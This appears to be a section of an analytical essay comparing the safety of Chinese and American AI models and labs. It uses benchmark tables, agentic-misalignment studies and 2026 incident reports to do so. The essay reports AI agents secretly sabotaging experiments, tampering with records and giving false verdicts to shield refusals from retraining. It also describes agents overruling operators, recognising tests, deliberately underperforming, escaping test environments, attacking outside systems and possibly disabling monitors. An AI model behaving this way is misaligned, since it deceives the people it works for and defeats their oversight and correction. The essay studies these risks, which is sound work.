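*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison from the same laboratory, scored 14 models on nine dimensions, including deception, deliberate underperformance, manipulation and honesty under pressure. Higher scores indicate safer behaviour, and the overall score is a simple average of the nine.

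| Model | Country | Overall | Honesty under pressure | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 74.9 | 63.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 73.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | China | 71.3 | 39.7 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 70.9 | 75.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | United States | 70.2 | 46.2 | 32.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | France | 69.5 | 40.0 | 32.2 |
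| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 69.2 | 35.7 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 68.4 | 41.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | United States | 66.7 | 40.8 | 30.0 |
| InternLM3-8B | China | 66.1 | 39.3 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | China | 64.6 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | China | 62.2 | 40.2 | 1.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 62.1 | 45.0 | 11.1 |

A model's nationality only weakly predicts its rank. The six American models average 70.6 and the seven Chinese ones 67.1, and the American model scores higher in 31 of the 42 possible American-Chinese pairings. The 3.5-point gap between the averages is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst Chinese models, which is almost 13 points.

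Size probably accounts for most of that gap. The bottom four models are all Chinese, but they are also all small or lightweight versions, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues found tend to be less honest whoever makes them. Without the Flash and Air versions and the models of 30 billion parameters or fewer, the four remaining American models average 72.0 and the three Chinese ones average 71.5. Seven models are too few to prove that the two countries' models are equal, but the full table is no better evidence that they differ.

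Manipulation accounts for 1.5 points of the overall gap, because the Chinese average on it is about 14 points lower than the American one. The five models that scored below 5% were four Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers link low scores to the reasoning models that spread during 2025. Qwen2.5-72B, an older Chinese model, scored about as well as American models of its generation.

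Models that were safe in one way were not necessarily safe in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easily the most honest under pressure but among the worst on manipulation. The researchers write that no model leads on more than two dimensions, but their results show GPT-4o leading or tying for the lead on four.

Kimi's first place also depends on which dimensions the average includes. One of the nine concerns knowledge useful for building weapons, which is a question of misuse. Without that dimension, Kimi falls to fourth, behind GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

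### How agents behave at work

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they take actions as well as answer questions. At the end of September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 200 documents about agents that run on Chinese models. The review found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get around limits, The Straits Times reported. Most were controlled experiments, and many of those deliberately provoked failures. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

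In one of these studies, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid for simulated contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer wanted. Agents made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and in 84% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception by the three Chinese models rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models produced similar results.

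In another study, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 American and Chinese agents tasks that they couldn't finish properly because tools were broken or files were missing. Agents from both countries sometimes hid the failure by guessing, substituting other sources or making up results. The researchers distinguished this from ordinary errors because the agents had information showing that the task had failed.

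Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, told Reuters that these were "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems". If he is right, an AGI from either country might have the same problem.

The most recent comparison, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), is also the hardest to turn into a ranking. It tested models from both countries in simulated jobs. In one, some agents secretly sabotaged an experiment that they were supposed to run but objected to. In another, a founder asked the agent to tidy up company files, which meant hiding evidence of fraud. In the third, a model had to judge whether another model had followed orders, after being told that an honest verdict would be used to train a model out of refusing on moral grounds.

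| Model | Country | Secretly sabotaged the experiment | Tampered with records | Gave a false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 0% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 0% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 55% | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | China | 0% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 5% | 85% | 14% |

The Chinese models did worst on the fraud task, in which a user asks the model to tamper with records. Grok 4.3, an American model, tampered with them in 95% of runs. Tampering at a user's request is a form of misuse. Sabotage and false verdicts matter more for loss of control, because in those cases the model acts against the people it works for. An American model had the highest rate of each.

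Claude's false verdicts show how a model can be hard to control without being malicious. The other model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and Claude's false verdicts were meant to protect those refusals. Opus 4.8's rate of false verdicts fell from 74% to 3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence for training, so the expected consequence was driving its answers. When it could decline to judge, it still gave a false verdict in 17% of cases. Developers can't rely on a model to help train other models if it misreports results to preserve values it favours, even good ones.

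Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They developed the scenarios by searching for failures in particular models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and various Claude models, and a similar search aimed at DeepSeek might have found just as many failures. They ran the sabotage and fraud scenarios only 20 times per model, so a model that never sabotaged the experiment could still have a true sabotage rate of up to about 16%. Two of the five researchers work for Anthropic, which makes the unflattering results for Claude more credible, but the comparison with other companies could still be unfair.

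Open disobedience was much more common than secret sabotage. In 10 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team. DeepSeek V4 did so in 8 runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 13. This is less alarming than sabotage because people can correct an agent that admits what it has done, but it still means that many models from both countries will overrule their operators.

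### Models that recognise a test

All these results are a guide to how a model behaves in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. Neo Research, a Singaporean company that tests AI models, measured evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, in which a fictional situation threatens the model's goals or continued operation. The South China Morning Post covered the results in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model in the study.

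A low score isn't necessarily reassuring. DeepSeek V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it sometimes recognised the fictional set-up, and the researchers attributed its low score to weaker reasoning rather than greater honesty. Chinese models may therefore recognise such set-ups more often as they improve. Clement Neo, the company's co-founder, said that Western companies such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this type of risk, while Chinese companies had concentrated on capabilities.

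Awareness can make an unsafe model look safe. Let *b* be how often a model misbehaves when it thinks a situation is real, and *w* the share of tests that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognises, the tester sees a misbehaviour rate of

(1 − *w*) × *b*.

Suppose three models misbehave in 10% of real situations. If we use Neo Research's scores for *w*, the tester would measure a rate of 2% for the model as aware as Claude, 4% for the one as aware as Kimi and 8.3% for the one as aware as DeepSeek. The third model would look about four times as dangerous as the first, although all three misbehave equally often in use.

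Real models don't follow the formula exactly. In the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 where it mentioned that it might be in a test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't, so suspecting a test didn't make it behave well. The 14 models in *DeepSight* averaged 95% on a measure of whether models change their behaviour under evaluation, which suggests that they rarely did.

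Awareness also varies with the test. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in at most 10% of runs of the sabotage scenario, far below their scores from Neo Research. This may be partly because Lynch and colleagues counted only awareness that a model put in writing, and partly because less artificial scenarios are harder to recognise as tests. Either way, a model doesn't have one fixed level of awareness that testers could use to correct its scores.

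*Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the American think tank IAPS, argues that a model's awareness of being tested undermines tests of what it can do as well as tests of what it tends to do. For example, a model could deliberately fail a test of its hacking ability so that its developer releases it with weaker protections.

Awareness of being tested can also distort refusal scores. The biotechnology company LatchBio gave Kimi K3 tasks it should refuse on biosecurity grounds. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes seven ways the model showed awareness of being tested. In one case it reasoned about what a grader would look for, though there was no grader, and then refused. It might have responded differently to a criminal who made the same request in a more natural setting.

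Good scores from the most capable models therefore deserve the most suspicion, and most of those models are currently American. A model may behave better in tests because it is better aligned, because it is better at recognising tests, or both, so a Chinese model may score worse only because it recognises tests less often.

### The incidents of 2026

Unauthorised actions outside controlled studies avoid part of this problem, because someone is actually harmed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of the company's cyber evaluations in July 2026. METR investigated the attack and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal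 the answers.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face or to work together, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The incident is therefore a much clearer failure of control than a model helping a criminal, even though the agents apparently did not aim to harm anyone.

According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Both companies later paused some of their work.

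Smaller American companies have had accidents too. Xbow, whose agents look for security holes in clients' systems with permission, forgot to switch on its guardrails during a laboratory test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that an agent broke into a system, stole login details and used them to explore further. Xbow publicly described the accident about seven months later.

The known Chinese cases are less serious. Researchers developing ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, reported that it had connected to an outside machine without instructions and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped it, and The Straits Times reports no evidence that it established itself on the outside machine. In September, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and tried to forge user requests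 and get around safeguards. DeepSeek tightened its access controls in response.

In August the American security firm Frontier Security announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. Unlike the American models in some earlier cases, it did not try to break into other companies' websites, according to The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026). Reuters still found no evidence of an escape by a Chinese model in its review at the end of September, perhaps because leaving a test environment isn't the same as establishing a presence on the wider internet.

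### Why a count of incidents misleads

On the public record, American agents have done more unauthorised damage than Chinese ones. Taken at face value, that is evidence against the claim that Chinese AI is less safe. But the number of incidents the public hears about is a product of several things:

reported incidents = agent runs × incidents per run × share detected × share disclosed.

The number of incidents per run depends on a model's ability as well as its alignment. Kimi K3, for example, made much less progress than the best American models in the simulated network attack. Two models could be equally likely to try to break into another company, but only the more capable one would succeed. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said in September that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they encountered such cases.

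American companies probably also run more agents, since they have far more computing power. A company that runs a thousand agents in a cyber evaluation has many more chances of an accident than one that runs ten. Neither country's companies publish the number of runs, so outsiders can't calculate an accident rate.

Detecting these incidents often depends on the victim noticing them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed its breaches about three months after the first. When an agent misuses its own developer's computers, there is no outside victim to report it. The ROME and DeepSeek cases became public only because the developers described them.

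Open weights make detection even harder. Moonshot can watch agents that run on its own service, but it can't see what a downloaded copy of Kimi does on someone else's computer. Open weights also make it harder to assign an incident to a country. Some of the agents in the Reuters review ran on Chinese models but had developers or operators outside China. If an American company ran such an agent and it broke into a hospital's computer systems, the incident might be counted as Chinese in one list and American in another.

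The two countries probably differ most in disclosure. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because "incidents might not be publicly reported". Chinese companies rarely publish safety results for their models, so a lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that none have happened. American companies face more pressure to disclose from journalists and from employees willing to speak, though they also have reasons to withhold information.

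An invented example shows how far these differences could distort the count.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 10 million | 5 million |
| Serious incidents per million runs | 1 | 4 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share detected | 80% | 50% |
| Share of detected incidents disclosed | 75% | 10% |
| Reported incidents | 6 | 1 |

Country B has had twice as many incidents as Country A, and its agents are four times as likely to cause one. But B reports one incident and A reports six, so a newspaper that counted only the reports would conclude that A was much more dangerous.

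The same single report could also come from a safe Country B. Its agents might have caused only two serious incidents in five million runs, and its developers might have detected both and disclosed one. Its rate would then be 0.4 per million, less than half of Country A's. The count can't distinguish between these possibilities without some idea of what share of incidents each country detects and discloses.

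Reports from victims are a partial check, because a foreign company that has been broken into has no reason to protect a Chinese developer. If Chinese agents had often attacked foreign targets on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, some victims would probably have said so. The lack of such reports is modest evidence that these attacks have been rare. It is weaker evidence about smaller break-ins, which a victim might blame on ordinary criminals, and almost no evidence about accidents inside Chinese companies.

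## Why evidence from present systems may not carry over to AGI

Nobody has built an AGI, so all the evidence about a Chinese or an American one comes from weaker systems and the companies that make them. Using that evidence to support the claim requires four assumptions. The first is that the tests measure the kind of safety an AGI would need, and the second is that the companies resemble the project that would build one. The third is that China would behave in the lead much as it does from behind. The fourth is that the safety gap between the two countries' models comes from the countries themselves, rather than from something that will soon change. Someone who is 80% sure of each assumption, and treats them as independent, should be only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% sure that all four hold. If one failed, the claim could still be true, but today's gap would be much weaker evidence for it.

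### What a safety score measures

Refusing harmful requests doesn't show that a model would let its developer correct it or switch it off. Present models also have few opportunities to escape control, so they may behave well partly because they lack the means to do otherwise. An AGI might be able to recognise a test, hide its plans and copy itself to computers that nobody is watching.

Safety scores can also rise without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order as that score. About half of the benchmarks largely did. In the examples below, a correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always looked safer, and −1 that they always looked less safe.

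| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral wrongs | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Chinese models trail American ones by roughly six to nine months. That lag alone would make them look less safe on a test of moral knowledge, even if developers in both countries took equal care. But more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, so the lag should have made Chinese models look slightly safer on that measure. This counts against the idea that DeepSeek did badly in CAISI's jailbreak test merely because it was behind. The pattern may have changed since 2024, because leading companies now add protections when their models become more dangerous.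 *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of +0.34 between models' knowledge and their resistance to jailbreaks across 41 models.

Benchmarks with the same label may not measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of reasoning ranked the models in similar orders, but tests of refusal often did not, and some pairs of refusal tests gave unrelated or opposite rankings. The scoring method, such as having another AI model grade the answers, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept they were meant to measure did. Two evaluators could therefore rank Chinese and American models differently on "refusal" without either making a mistake. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement doesn't prove the tests are bad, because safety may consist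 of several separate traits. If safety does consist of separate traits, a single score can't settle whether one country's models are safer than another's.

Wang and colleagues found that models which did well at refusing harmful tasks also tended to resist jailbreaks, with a correlation of +0.72 after adjusting for knowledge. The result most relevant to loss of control is that refusing harmful tasks had little correlation (+0.13) with avoiding blackmail and leaks as agents in fictional scenarios. The study covered only 19 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. If this result holds, CAISI's refusal tests are poor evidence about which models would act against the people they work for.

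A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. One of these agent tests counted a model as safe if it attempted a harmful task and failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got the best score on that test, though it was one of the least capable of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared. An AGI would be able to complete such tasks, so incompetence would not make it safe.

Most benchmarks also test only for known dangers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 170 used predetermined triggers to test for known risks, while only two looked for unforeseen ones. Nearly four in five relied on pass rates, which count a rude answer and a disaster as equal failures. In a separate review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, cited in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical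 tests to compare results.

An AI model can pass every safety test and still fail often enough in use to cause a disaster. A model that fails in 0.3% of runs would have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AGI with the same failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million important actions. This calculation also assumes that the AGI behaves the same way in tests as in use. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

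The best reply is that a refusal score can be good evidence about a company even if it is poor evidence about an AGI. Jailbreaks are a familiar problem with published defences, so a company that can't or won't deal with them seems unlikely to solve the harder problem of aligning an AGI. Wang and colleagues provide some support for this. After adjusting for models' knowledge, they found that the developer's identity accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety rankings on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. But a company that publishes its weights knows that users can remove refusals, so it might neglect them and still work hard on alignment.

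### The leading laboratory

A single project would build the first AGI, so what matters is how careful that project is. Let *w*ᵢ be the chance that company *i* is the one in its country to build AGI, and *r*ᵢ the risk of catastrophe if it does. The country's risk is then

R = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ.

Suppose Country A has one careful company and two careless ones, while Country B has three that are all middling.

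| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from company 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Risk from company 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Risk from company 3 | 40% | 20% |
| Simple average | 30% | 20% |
| National risk if company 1 is 80% likely to build AGI, and the others 10% each | 16% | 20% |
| National risk if company 2 is 80% likely to build AGI, and the others 10% each | 37% | 20% |

Country B looks safer on average, but Country A is safer if its careful company is well ahead. If a careless company takes the lead, Country A's risk more than doubles, even if no company changes its practices.

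The scores and shifting ranks in the AI Safety Index show that American companies differ enough in safety for the choice of company to matter. Comparing Anthropic with DeepSeek would tell us little if the main competitors to build AGI turned out to be SpaceXAI and Moonshot.

The company that wins may also be less careful than the average company in its country. If precautions take time, a company that skips them is more likely to finish first, so a high *w* may go with a high *r*. But the most careful American companies are currently among the most capable, perhaps because they can afford both safety staff and large training runs.

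National averages are still useful to someone who has no idea which company will build AGI first. Some evidence also applies to every company in a country. California's disclosure law covers all the large American developers that do business there, and weak protection for whistleblowers affects workers at every Chinese company. If a different company takes the lead, this kind of evidence remains much more relevant than a jailbreak test of one company's model.

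### A government project or a stolen model

If either government came to see AGI as a decisive weapon, it might take over its country's leading laboratory or start its own project instead of leaving development to companies. Much of the present evidence would then no longer apply. A secret Chinese project would have no public chatbot for the CAC to approve, and a secret American one would have no reason to publish a safety framework. Neither would release its weights. If only officials could use the model, how well it refuses harmful requests from the public would hardly matter.

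Secrecy made the two sides of the Cold War more alike in at least one way, since both governments hid a release of radioactive material for more than thirty years. In December 1949, the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine in a secret experiment, and people living downwind did not learn about it until 1986. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plant near Kyshtym. The explosion did far more damage than the Hanford release, and the Soviet government did not acknowledge it until 1989.

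A state project might be safer in some ways, because it would have no domestic rival to beat and its government could pay for any amount of testing. But Congress can question the officials in charge of a secret American programme and cut off its money, while nobody outside the Communist Party's leadership has comparable power over a Chinese one. For people who worry mainly about the suppression of bad news, the claim that a Chinese AGI would be less safe might therefore be stronger if both projects were secret and run by governments than if they were run by today's companies.

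Theft would make it harder to classify an AGI as Chinese or American. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied. A stolen AGI would keep the behaviour its developer had trained into it, but the thief would not get the monitoring systems around it or the staff who understood it. If the original was well aligned, the copy would be too, at least until the thief retrained it.

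The quality of a laboratory's security therefore belongs in the comparison. Suppose an American AGI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, there is a 30% chance that someone steals it, and a stolen copy carries a separate 30% risk. The total risk is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 18%.

A Chinese project with a 15% risk and perfect security would be safer overall, even though its AGI would be less well aligned. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies if American spies steal from a Chinese laboratory.

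### How China would have come to lead

How much of the present evidence would apply to a Chinese project that reached AGI first depends on how it had overtaken the Americans.

| How China took the lead | What would differ from today | What would happen to present evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American companies paused | Chinese companies would be much the same, but might know what danger had caused the pause | Most of it would still apply |
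| Chinese companies got enough advanced chips | They could afford more monitoring and would have less need to release weights | Evidence about open release and cut corners would lose force |
| A Chinese company found a better method | The AGI might work differently from present models | Tests of present models would lose force, but evidence about institutions would not |

The link between chips and openness matters because much of the evidence concerns models that anyone can download. A CNN report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 attributes Chinese companies' open releases partly to their limited hardware and investment. The Russian news site The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users a few days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. A company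 short of computing power gains users by letting other people run its model. With plenty of chips, it could keep the model closed and charge for it, as American companies do.

The Chinese government might end open release even if developers don't get more chips. The draft export controls of October 2026 would require a licence for models with at least two trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. If officials treat publishing weights as an export, the next Kimi might need a licence, and an AGI almost certainly would.

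A Chinese lead would also attract more government attention. Officials who had ignored the risk of losing control of a chatbot might take that risk very seriously in a system that could threaten their own power, or they might order the developer to hurry while a narrow lead lasted.

None of these three routes would by itself give China a free press or independent safety organisations, so an argument for the claim that relies on those absences would not be affected. At least one of the routes would undermine an argument that relies on open models being easy to jailbreak.

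### Kimi K3 and borrowed behaviour

Chinese and American developers constantly learn from each other, which makes it harder to compare their models by country. DeepSeek published its method for training the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and American researchers soon reproduced the approach in small models. If a widely used training method makes models manipulative or deceptive, the problem will appear in both countries' models.

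Distillation may connect the models more directly. In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's launch, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are under American export controls, and had used others in Thailand. Moonshot denied the distillation accusations, Antena 3 reports.

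The public evidence for the July allegation was thin. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of proof. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV said that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available for long enough. But according to The Insider, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That suggests its training data contained a lot of Claude's writing. It doesn't show which version of Claude wrote it, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately.

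The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, citing Bloomberg, reports a later and more detailed accusation by Anthropic that Moonshot used 5,380 fake accounts to pass nearly 300,000 of its own users' queries to Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as Kimi's and then used them for training, and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did similar things. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. China's commerce ministry had already said that claims of industrial distillation had no factual or legal basis.

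If the accusation is true, Moonshot was willing to deceive its users and break another company's rules. That is some evidence about its character, but American companies have also broken rules to get training data. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The more important question for AGI is what a model learns from training on another model's output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned Claude's general skills but not its hacking skills. K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting browser flaws, compared with 76% for the leading American models, a much wider gap than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers, so a company training on Claude's output would find few to copy. Moonshot may also have spent less effort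 on hacking. If the filters explain the gap, an American company's system-level safeguards made a Chinese model less dangerous.

Good behaviour may spread in the same way, but probably only on the surface. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can pass on hidden traits through data that looks unrelated to them. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect generally failed when the two models had started from different base models. Kimi, which has a different base model from Claude, would therefore probably learn what Claude visibly does, such as refusing politely, but not necessarily whatever makes Claude behave well when it is not being observed.

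Borrowing from stronger models makes present comparisons misleading in both directions. A test of Kimi may partly measure the alignment work done on Claude, which would make Chinese alignment work look better than it is. But a Chinese company that built AGI first would have no stronger model to copy, so it would have to solve its hardest safety problems with its own methods and other researchers' published work. Its record as a follower would tell us little about how well it could do that.

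### Lasting and temporary causes

Bayes' rule shows how much a gap in test results should change someone's mind. Take two explanations. One is that lasting national causes, such as a lack of independent scrutiny, make Chinese models less safe. The other is that the gap comes only from the capability lag and open release. Someone starts with 50% on each. A gap between today's models is 90% likely on the first explanation and 80% likely on the second, so the probability of lasting causes after seeing one is

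(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The gap may be enormous and beyond statistical doubt, but it has barely changed the answer, because both explanations predicted it.

Now suppose that researchers compare models of equal ability, hosted in the same way, and the gap remains. That result is 80% likely if the causes are lasting and 20% likely if they are temporary, so the probability becomes

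(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

If the gap had disappeared, the probability would have fallen to 20%. One matched comparison is more informative here than many unmatched ones. Ten unmatched tests would raise the probability to 76% if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same lag and open weights affect all of them.

A third explanation is that one company is careless and its country has little to do with it. Suppose this explanation also makes a surviving gap 80% likely, and each of the three starts at one third. The probability of lasting national causes is then

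0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 44%.

To tell whether a safety difference comes from a company's country or from its own practices, researchers would need matched comparisons of several companies in each country. The few matched results so far are mixed. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss seems to have resisted jailbreaks much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, but the larger Chinese and American models in *DeepSight* had almost the same average score.

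### How long habits last

People who think that present practice is a good guide can accept all of this and still argue that organisations change slowly. A company that has never tested for loss of control has no staff who know how to do it and no manager whose job is to act on the results, and it can't fill these gaps overnight when a model first becomes dangerous. NASA still had many of the habits that led to the loss of *Challenger* when it lost *Columbia* 17 years later.

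Other habits have changed faster. For example, Chinese mining deaths have fallen, and Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. American habits can also change for the worse. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause unilaterally less than three years after first making it.

How much weight present habits deserve depends on when AGI arrives. If a national difference has a 15% chance of disappearing each year, it has a 72% chance of lasting two years (0.85²) but a 20% chance of lasting ten (0.85¹⁰). People who expect AGI by 2028 should therefore give much more weight to evidence from today's companies than people who expect it in the late 2030s. Some differences also disappear faster than others. A company can copy a jailbreak defence in months, while the Communist Party's control of the press has lasted since 1949.

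A gap on a test that measures the wrong thing is uninformative however long it lasts. If refusal scores are unrelated to alignment, for example, even a refusal gap that lasts twenty years won't help predict which country's AGI would escape control.

### What audits and safety cases could add

Benchmarks test a finished model from outside, but much of what matters for AGI happens inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify developers' safety and security claims using non-public information. Auditors could see how a company trains its models and divides its computing power, read the records of its decisions and interview staff. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally and its protection against theft.

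Such access could answer several questions that now prevent the comparison. An auditor could find out whether a Chinese company that publishes no test results has run any tests. The auditor could also count the agents a company runs and those that break their limits, which would give a rate instead of a list of incidents. Staff might reveal in an interview whether anyone has ever stopped a launch.

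Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an AI audit can provide. The lowest matches the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second requires more access and examines the company as a whole, and they recommend that the most advanced developers adopt it soon. The highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, since a new model can make a finding outdated within days.

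An audit would be useful for comparing countries only if the auditors had similar access and standards in both. If auditors in the United States could interview staff freely while those in China saw only documents the company had selected, a clean report from China would mean much less. Neither government is likely to let the other's experts inspect its best laboratory. Auditors from a third country might be acceptable to both, or each country's auditors could check the other's methods on models whose weights are public. Auditors also need to be financially independent, because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it.

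A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The developer has to state what could go wrong, explain why it won't, and give evidence for each step of the argument, so that a critic can challenge the weakest step.

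Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), describe four kinds of argument that a developer could make about an advanced AI system:

- The system isn't able to cause a catastrophe.
- The controls around it would stop it from causing one.
- It could cause one but can be relied on not to.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Much of the reassurance about present models rests on evidence that they lack dangerous abilities. British and American testers found, for example, that Kimi K3 couldn't fully take over any of 41 vulnerable targets. No developer in either country could make that argument about an AGI, and nobody yet knows how to prove that such a system is reliably aligned. The case for its safety would have to rest mostly on controls, so tests of monitoring and containment are more relevant to AGI than tests of refusal.

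A safety case also helps with comparison because it shows how protections combine. Suppose a Chinese AGI has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and its developer's monitoring would miss a dangerous action 10% of the time. The risk that both protections fail is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If an American AGI has a 10% chance of being misaligned, but its developer's monitoring would miss half of all dangerous actions, the risk is 5%. An alignment benchmark would rank the American system first, even though it is more dangerous. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the two protections fail independently, and a misaligned AGI might deliberately disable its monitors. A good safety case would have to address that possibility.

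A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A developer in either country that expects to win a race to AGI would have an even stronger reason to assume its system is safe.
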